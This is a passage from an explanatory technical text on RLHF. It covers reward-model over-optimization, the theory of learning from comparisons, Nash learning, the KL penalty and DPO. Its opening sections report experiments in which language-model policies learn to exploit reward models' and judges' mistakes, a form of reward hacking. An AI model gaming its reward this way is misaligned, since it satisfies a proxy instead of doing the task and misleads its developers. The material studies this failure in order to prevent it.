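| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Program that checks the answer | – | 61% → 65% |

With every judge, acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. On a larger test of 500 problems, training with the program's reward raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. A smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, did not improve detectably even with the program's reward, so the judge's mistakes can't fully explain the lack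 of improvement in that case. Unlike in the runs of Gao and colleagues, accuracy in Wang's runs hardly improved at first, and the policies exploited the judges' mistakes from the start of training.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimization is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough and that developers have to check the final system with fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts.

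### The same failure in standard RL

A hand-written reward is also a proxy. If the thermostat's sensor hangs next to the heater, a policy can earn full reward while the rest of the room stays cold. RL researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and Gao and colleagues treat over-optimization of reward models as a special case of it. They cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who tested misspecified rewards in a range of RL environments and found abrupt changes in some.

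Theory suggests that few proxy rewards are safe to optimize without limit. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. This applies to both learned and handwritten rewards.

A handwritten reward is short enough to read, and once the designer notices the flaw in the thermostat's reward, moving the sensor fixes it. A learned reward model's errors are spread through a large network, and nobody can list them in advance. They are likely to be most serious where training data is sparse, on responses that the policy used to generate the comparisons would rarely produce. Distance from the starting model is therefore a useful warning sign in RLHF, and this is one reason for the KL penalty. An agent that begins with random behaviour and a handwritten reward has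 no comparable starting point.

### Choosing and maintaining a reward model

#### Size and scoring cost

A larger reward model withstands more optimization, but it needs more memory and more computation per score. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy. A reward model with a scalar output is fast for its size because the response is already written when scoring starts, so the network can process all the tokens in parallel in a single forward pass. The policy needed a separate pass for each token it wrote.

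#### Judges that write out an assessment

Developers can also prompt or train a language model to judge responses in words. If the judge only answers "A" or "B", it uses about as much compute as a model that outputs a scalar. If it first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 500 more forward passes, run one after another. Comparing responses in pairs adds more compute. With eight responses to a prompt, a scalar reward model computes 8 scores, while a judge that compares every pair in both orders makes 56 comparisons.

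Raychev and colleagues tested whether judges benefit from reasoning before they answer. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate their 32-billion-parameter model of Reddit votes, then used the judges to train creative-writing policies by online DPO, with the judge comparing new pairs of responses from the current policy. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, but they were usually worse as a source of reward. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the 32-billion-parameter model.

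Training a judge further could also lead to a worse policy. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. Larger answer-only judges, however, continued to produce better policies, and a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge.

These results are suggestive, but they don't show that reasoning itself does harm, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. One kind learned by imitation and the other by GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter model that rated the policies was also an answer-only judge, so it may have favoured the policies from answer-only judges because it shared their preferences. When a different and larger model compared the best outputs, those policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with chance. High ratings also did not guarantee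 good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run began with the same line.

#### Ensembles

Reward models trained on the same task tend to make different mistakes, so if one overrates a response, the others may not. One can average their scores or, more cautiously, take the lowest. As Wolf and colleagues note, however, all $k$ reward models then have to score every response. Averaging the models' parameters instead produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one reward model.

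#### New comparisons during training

Collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them addresses the cause of the problem. Gao and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that if the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,\beta d$, and going from four to eight would add only about $0.7\,\beta d$ more. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

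Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy trained by PPO and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and for most variants the gains diminished after the third. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest, though it takes more compute each round. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also safer, because policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

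#### Replacement by a verifiable reward

When a program can check the result, developers can drop the reward model, which saves its memory and scoring pass. Wang's experiment suggests that this can also lead a model to learn to solve problems rather than to convince a judge. But the check has to capture what the designer wants. Unit tests that cover only a few inputs reward a program that handles just those inputs, which is the original form of reward hacking.

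## Whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from rewards

A comparison shows which of two responses is better, but not the score of either. Comparisons therefore carry less information than rewards, and learning from them might take new algorithms or far more data. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that under certain conditions existing RL algorithms are enough and need no additional rollouts.

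Wang and colleagues count two costs separately: samples, which are rollouts in the environment, and queries, which are comparisons by people. The environment is an MDP with $H$ steps per rollout and no visible reward. People's choices follow a hidden reward $r^*$, so that they prefer rollout $\tau_1$ to rollout $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(r^*(\tau_1)-r^*(\tau_2)\big)$$

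The link function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is the logistic function.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

The proof uses a program, the preference-to-reward interface, that stands between an ordinary RL algorithm and the people. The RL algorithm requests a reward for each rollout, as it would from an environment, and the interface supplies one:

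1. Start with a class of candidate reward functions. Run a random policy once to get a fixed rollout $\tau_0$.
2. When the RL algorithm requests the reward of a rollout $\tau$, compute $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$ under every remaining candidate.
3. If the candidates agree to within a small tolerance, return the value from any of them without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, ask people to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, and use the link function to convert the share of wins into a reward difference. If $\tau$ wins 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$. Return this number.
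5. Discard the candidates that fit the measured differences poorly.

Suppose the thermostat's reward is an unknown weighted sum of two features, the minutes near the target temperature and the number of times the heater switches on. Measuring two rollouts that differ from $\tau_0$ in different ways determines both weights, at least approximately. The interface can then score further rollouts without another query.

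For more complex reward classes, the number of rollouts people have to judge depends on the eluder dimension, $d$. This is roughly the most times a candidate reward function can fit all earlier measurements and still be clearly wrong about the next rollout. For a reward that is linear in $k$ features, $d$ is about $k$, up to a logarithmic factor.

The theorem starts from an RL algorithm that finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one from $C(\epsilon,\delta)$ rollouts, with probability at least $1-\delta$, even if every reward is off by up to $g(\epsilon)$. With the interface, the algorithm finds such a policy from the same number of rollouts, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The number of queries is at most

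$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

Wang and colleagues compare their method with two simpler ones. The first asks people about every rollout, so their workload grows with the number of rollouts and training has to pause for their answers. The second learns the whole reward function before RL, which requires data on everything a good policy might do. Collecting that data from scratch is at least as hard as RL itself.

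The interface can still require many human comparisons. For an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions in which people compare single steps, the bounds are about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ rollouts and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ queries. The query bound is larger by a factor of $SA/(\alpha^2H)$, which is far above 1 in most problems.

If people compare whole rollouts, the interface returns only one reward per rollout, so the RL algorithm must be able to learn from that. This can be restrictive, since *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a fundamental separation between feedback on outcomes and feedback on each step.

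### The conditions

The true reward must be among the candidates. Otherwise the remaining candidates may agree on a wrong reward, and the interface will return it without asking anyone. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* analyses a related case, in which developers fit a linear reward model to a fixed dataset although the true reward is not linear. The bound on the policy's shortfall then contains a constant term that more data does not reduce.

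The RL algorithm must also tolerate small reward errors. In finite MDPs, every algorithm tolerates errors of about $\epsilon/H$ per step, because $H$ such errors add up to at most about $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues show how to make any other algorithm tolerate errors of up to $1/C$. But with $g=1/C$ in the theorem, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of rollouts, which cancels the interface's main advantage.

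The remaining condition is that the link function is known and its slope is never below some $\alpha>0$. Two lemmas show why this condition is needed. In the first, people make no errors and always prefer outcome A to B, and B to C. The policy can choose B for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of A and C.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Expected reward of the gamble | Reward of B | Better choice |
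|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 and −1 | −0.25 | 0 | B |
| 1, 0 and −0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | The gamble |

Noiseless choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so two sets of rewards can fit every comparison but have different best policies. In that case, no amount of data can identify the best policy. The link function for noiseless choices jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it has no positive minimum slope. The interface therefore relies on noise to estimate distances. An outcome that wins 60% of the time is probably only a little better, and one that wins 95% of the time is much better.

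The other lemma concerns an unknown link function. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90.3% of the time. The logistic link explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight segments explains them just as well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C is worth −0.024 under the first explanation and +0.005 under the second, so the best choice depends on which link is right. (The paper prints the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make B better in both cases, but the lemma holds once they are exchanged.)

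Both examples involve a gamble, but a language model that writes a single response does not face one, because its transitions are deterministic. Ranking the responses to each prompt is therefore enough to identify the best one. The sizes of the reward differences matter if the objective includes a KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, or if the model uses tools whose results are uncertain.

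### Lopsided comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the link function flattens quickly as the difference in reward grows. Its slope is about 0.2 at a difference of 1 and about 0.000045 at a difference of 10. The bound on queries contains $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the minimum slope, so raising the largest difference from 1 to 10 multiplies that factor by about 19 million. Wang and colleagues leave this exponential growth as an open problem.

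The fixed rollout $\tau_0$ contributes to the problem because it comes from a random policy. Once almost every new rollout beats it, the comparisons hardly distinguish a good rollout from an excellent one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, address this in online RLHF, where people compare new responses during training. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, regularly replaces the policy that supplies the second response with a better policy, which keeps the differences in reward small. They prove that the number of samples grows with $R^7$, where $R$ is the range of the reward, provided that preference probabilities are linear in known features. Exponential growth is therefore avoidable in principle, but the gain may be modest in practice because $R^7$ exceeds $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 22.

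Chen and colleagues also tested two sources for the second response in each comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model in place of people. When both responses came from the current policy, the policy's win rate against the initial model rose from 87% after the second round to 91% after the third. When one response came from the initial model, the win rate rose only from 87% to 89%, and the distribution of reward scores hardly changed.

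### Preferences without a best response

So far, people's choices have followed a hidden reward. A population's choices need not, even if every person in it is consistent. Suppose three groups of people rank responses A, B and C as follows:

| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 34% | A, B, C |
| 33% | B, C, A |
| 33% | C, A, B |

People's preferences among three responses can form a cycle. For example, 67% might prefer A to B, 67% B to C, and 66% C to A. Every response loses to another, so there is no best one. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of each pair would score A slightly above the others, because A has the highest average win rate. RL without a KL penalty would then learn to write only A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. If instead 66% preferred A to B and 67% preferred C to A, it would learn to write only B.

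Scholars of voting have studied such cycles since at least the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers met them in dueling bandits, one-step problems in which the learner picks two actions per round and sees only which one wins. A typical use is web search, where users' clicks show which of two rankings they prefer. Most early algorithms assumed a Condorcet winner, an action that beats every other. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed aiming for a von Neumann winner instead, an idea that, as Wang and colleagues note, scholars of voting had already studied under the name of maximal lotteries. A von Neumann winner is a policy, possibly randomized, that wins at least half the time against every other policy. It solves

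$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\pi'}\big[P(\tau\succ\tau')\big]$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. In the example, it writes A with probability 0.34, B with 0.32 and C with 0.34, and it wins half its comparisons against each response. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner. Choosing the response with the highest average win rate would be simpler, but adding copies of one response can change which one is chosen. The von Neumann winner does not have this flaw, which is useful for text because many responses are nearly identical.

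Wang and colleagues extend the idea to multi-step tasks by turning the problem into a two-player game. They make two copies of the MDP, and each player acts in one copy without seeing the other. A person compares the two rollouts, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

Each player in this game faces an MDP whose reward keeps changing as the opponent learns. Algorithms for such adversarial MDPs already exist, and each player can run one independently if people's choices depend only on the final states. Single-turn text always meets this condition because the final state contains the whole response. Known methods therefore still work, but they solve a harder problem than a single MDP with a fixed reward. It remains open whether an ordinary single-player algorithm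 could find a von Neumann winner.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this approach to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a random person prefers the first. The policy writes $y$, an opponent writes $y'$, and the policy gradient is

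$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\left(P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

This is REINFORCE where the reward is the predicted win probability, the baseline is one half, and the KL penalty has strength $\lambda$. The baseline doesn't require a value model because any policy wins half the time against itself.

In Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues propose, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. For an idealized version that stores a separate probability for each response, they prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after $n$ updates is at most $8/(\lambda^2(n+1))$. This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas many older methods for games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. Using that average would require storing many copies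 of the language model, which would take too much memory.

The choice of opponent mattered in Munos and colleagues' summarization experiments, which were judged by the large language model PaLM 2. A policy trained only against the initial model beat that model 94% of the time but won only 15% of comparisons with a standard RLHF policy. The best Nash-MD policy, whose opponent was mostly its current self, beat the RLHF policy 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this does not compare the two approaches fairly, because the preference and reward models may differ in quality and because they did not tune the methods thoroughly.

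*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play policy gradient converges, but finds that it may be unstable. The paper then adds a stabilizing step and tests the resulting method on language models.

How often cycles occur is less clear. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that a reward function can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair unless those choices contain a cycle. They also prove that at least one cycle is almost certain when three or more labelers rank many responses at random according to the Luce model, in which better responses tend to come first. However, in the Luce model the chance that a random person ranks one response above another is a Bradley–Terry probability, so the population as a whole has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem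 arise because a limited panel votes on very many responses. A single cycle among poor responses would also do little harm.

### How far the theory reaches practice

The interface collects human comparisons during RL, on exactly those rollouts where the candidate rewards disagree. The usual RLHF pipeline finishes collecting comparisons before RL begins, and a fixed dataset can't supply the ones the interface needs, so Wang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover that pipeline or rule out over-optimization. Pretraining reduces the problem because the initial model already writes many plausible responses for people to compare, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the quality of those responses limits the result.

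The interface would also be hard to run with neural reward models, because nobody can list all the networks that fit a set of comparisons. Developers could roughly approximate that set with an ensemble and send labelers the responses on which its members disagree.

Measuring rewards one at a time also takes many comparisons. For two evenly matched responses, estimating the reward difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 independent comparisons of the same pair. One person's repeated answers would not be independent, and answers from different people show how many prefer each response, not how strongly they prefer it. If everyone slightly prefers one response, it wins every comparison, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives a very large reward difference.

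The theory also assumes that a choice depends only on the two rollouts. In practice it may also depend on what the labeler read before, who is asking, or facts missing from the text, such as whether a program runs on the user's computer. Suppose half of all users want short answers and half want long ones. Each length wins half of the combined comparisons, so the reward model scores both equally, although no user is indifferent. An ordinary reward function can represent both preferences if the prompt shows which kind of user is asking. Otherwise, the reward model can learn only the labelers' average preference, which may differ from the average for another mix of users.

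## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

With the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the RLHF objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

and training averages it over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, on responses from the policy:

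$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero if the trained model and the starting model have identical output distributions, and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much additional reward is needed to offset a given distance between them.

According to Lambert, RLHF needs this penalty because it starts from a strong model, whereas a randomly initialized policy has nothing worth preserving. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

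### The best policy in closed form

The penalized problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

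If this expression replaces $r$ in the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the unnormalized weights are $0.5$, $0.3e\approx0.82$ and $0.2e^2\approx1.48$. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the second row of the table.

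| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and 7.4 for $\beta=0.5$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the probabilities, so it does not matter that comparisons leave that constant undetermined. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability however high its reward.

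Developers can't compute this policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. They need RL or some other method to approximate the policy.

### Whether the penalized problem is still an MDP

The usual PPO implementation folds the penalty into the reward and maximizes the expected value of

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Unlike the reward in an MDP, this reward depends on the policy. With $\beta=1$, the reward for the third response in the example is 2 when the policy equals the reference model and 1.03 when the policy is optimal.

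No other fixed reward would turn the example into a plain MDP either. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, but the penalized problem's only optimal policy gives some probability to all three responses.

Policy gradients still work. Differentiating the penalized objective produces one extra term, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. REINFORCE can therefore treat $\tilde r$ as a constant when differentiating, as long as it recomputes $\tilde r$ with the current policy.

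A slightly larger class of problems does include the penalty. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, subtract a strongly convex function $\Omega$ of the action probabilities from the value of each state:

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

"A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes" proves that a regularized MDP has a unique optimal policy and that value iteration and policy iteration, the classic methods of computing it, still converge. But regularization changes which policy is best. If $\Omega$ lies between $L$ and $U$, the new optimum falls short of the best return in the original MDP by at most $(U-L)/(1-\gamma)$. For the three responses with $\beta=1$, a one-step problem, this bound is 1.61 and the actual loss is 0.65.

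Their proofs assume a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 and use the same $\Omega$ in every state. For text, $\gamma$ is normally 1 and the reference probabilities change with each new token. Neither difference is a problem, because the regularization acts on one state at a time and responses have a maximum length, so the values can be computed backwards from the last token. *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026) includes a KL divergence from a fixed distribution in the value function, but that distribution is also the same in every state.

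Maximum-entropy RL is the special case with a uniform reference. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution over $A$ actions is $\log A-H(\pi)$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, so penalizing the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for robotics, does this to improve exploration. With a language model, a uniform reference would pull the policy towards random tokens, so RLHF uses as its reference a model that already produces good text.

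The KL penalty can also be split into a fixed part and an entropy bonus:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}]+\beta H(\pi)$$

RLHF is thus a maximum-entropy problem with the reward $r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which doesn't depend on the policy. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, this holds for the token-level MDP as well as for the bandit.

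### A fixed anchor and a moving one

Standard RL also uses KL divergence, but for a different purpose. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits the divergence between the new policy and the one just before it. PPO replaces this limit with clipping. Both keep a single update based on one batch from changing the policy too much, but the policy they compare against changes after each update.

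If every update in the example could be computed exactly, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1$ on the distance from the previous policy, the first update would give probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The second would give 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same as a penalty of strength $\beta=0.5$ on the distance from the starting model. After five updates, the third response would have a probability of 99%. In general, $k$ such updates give the same result as a penalty of strength $\beta/k$ on the distance from the starting model.

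Penalizing distance from a fixed reference policy changes which policy is optimal, while a reference that is updated during training only slows the policy's changes. Geist and colleagues therefore analyse the two cases separately, and compare the policy trained with a moving reference to the optimal policy of the original MDP. RLHF with PPO typically uses both kinds of reference.

Stopping training early is a cruder way to limit how far the model moves from the starting model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. The penalty can produce more proxy reward at the same divergence, but no more true reward.

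### The Bayesian reading

The closed form has the shape of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then normalizes the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, a procedure statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole rollouts and notes that the result was already known in the literature on control as inference.

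The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward model. Maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, so a user who asks for ten poems would get the same poem ten times. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that neither better exploration nor a more accurate reward would prevent it, because collapse is the correct solution when the only goal is to maximize reward. The posterior shifts probability towards better responses but keeps the variety of the prior.

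The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. In the example with $\beta=1$, one can sample from the target without any training by drawing a response from the reference model, accepting it with probability $e^{r-2}$, and drawing again if it is rejected. This accepts the three responses 14%, 37% and 100% of the time, and the accepted responses follow the target distribution, with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. For long texts, nearly every draw might be rejected, so training a policy is usually more practical.

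Another possible target distribution gives zero probability to any text with a swear word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Generative distributional control, an alternative method, minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. This is no longer equivalent to RL, but Korbak and colleagues report comparable results. They conclude that RL is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models, because reward maximization degenerates without a divergence term and minimizing a divergence works without RL.

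Their argument is strong against plain reward maximization but weaker against RL in general, because regularized MDPs, which have the same optimum, were an established part of RL before 2022. Korbak and colleagues concede that one may want only the best answer for tasks such as translation, though they still see benefits in a model that expresses its uncertainty.

Empirically, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ during RLHF training. The closed-form optimum partly explains this pattern. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy gains $\sigma^2/\beta$ in reward at a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. However, this compares optimal policies for different values of $\beta$, and the policies that a training run passes through need not be optimal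 for any $\beta$.

### Direct preference optimization

The closed form can also be used in reverse to infer a reward from a policy. In the example with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's log-ratios to the reference model are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus the constant $\log Z\approx1.03$.

Since Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences, $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes the log-ratios for the rewards in the reward model's loss. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, this gives

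$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Training on this loss needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of comparisons, and it generates no new responses.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the log-ratios rank incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution can still represent any Bradley–Terry preferences, because any reward function can be written as a scaled log-ratio after subtracting a constant for each prompt.

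DPO therefore shares RLHF's objective but is a form of supervised learning. The two methods produce exactly the same policy only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the comparisons cover the relevant responses and training reaches the optimum. With limited data, the loss does not directly constrain responses that appear in no pair, so experiments are needed to tell whether online RL does better.

### The token-level reading

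DPO's derivation treats the response as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues repeat it for the token-level MDP. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best penalized return from state $s$ onward. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, including the effect of penalties on later tokens. Summing these advantages over a response cancels the intermediate values, as it did for ordinary advantages, and leaves the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. Two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels when they are compared, which gives the DPO loss again.

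In the earlier two-token example, the policy writes "a" first with probability 0.6 and then "b" with probability 0.5, and only "ab" earns a reward of 1. If that policy is the reference model and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy raises these probabilities to 0.736 and 0.731.

| Response | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | +0.20 | +0.38 | +0.58 |
| aa | +0.20 | −0.62 | −0.42 |
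| b, then either token | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |

The totals for successful and failed responses differ by exactly 1. In "aa", the correct first token has a positive log-ratio and the incorrect second token has a negative one. With enough data, comparisons of whole responses can therefore teach a policy which tokens mattered, because the probabilities of all responses together determine the probability of each token.

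Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. When they inserted a false salary and job title into a summary, the log-ratios dropped at the false words and changed little elsewhere. These were a few hand-picked examples, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the effect is.

A second experiment used the log-ratios for beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Searching with five beams improved win rates by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, a common symptom of over-optimization.

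The theory also explains why DPO often makes even the chosen responses less likely. The log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over text from the reference model, equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so these responses resemble the text it generates and their probability tends to fall.

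#### Where deterministic transitions matter

The cancellation requires that each token fully determines the next state. If the environment can respond in several ways, the equation contains the expected value $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]$ instead of the value of the state that actually followed. Summing along a rollout then leaves an extra term:

$$\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

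Luck differs between two rollouts from the same prompt. Suppose a model runs the same web search in both and finds the answer in only one. The successful rollout is preferred, and DPO credits the model's tokens for a difference that the search engine caused.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each reward function in the token-level MDP corresponds to exactly one optimal $Q$-function. Their proof works backwards from the ends of responses and requires that the policy can never return to an earlier state. This condition holds for text, because its states form a tree, but not for MDPs in general.

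### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can sum over all responses, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens. Let $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. The common estimators are

$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

Suppose the policy gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.020. $K_1$ is +0.18 for the first token and −0.22 for the second, while $K_3$ is 0.016 and 0.027. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.020, but $K_3$ varies far less and is never negative.

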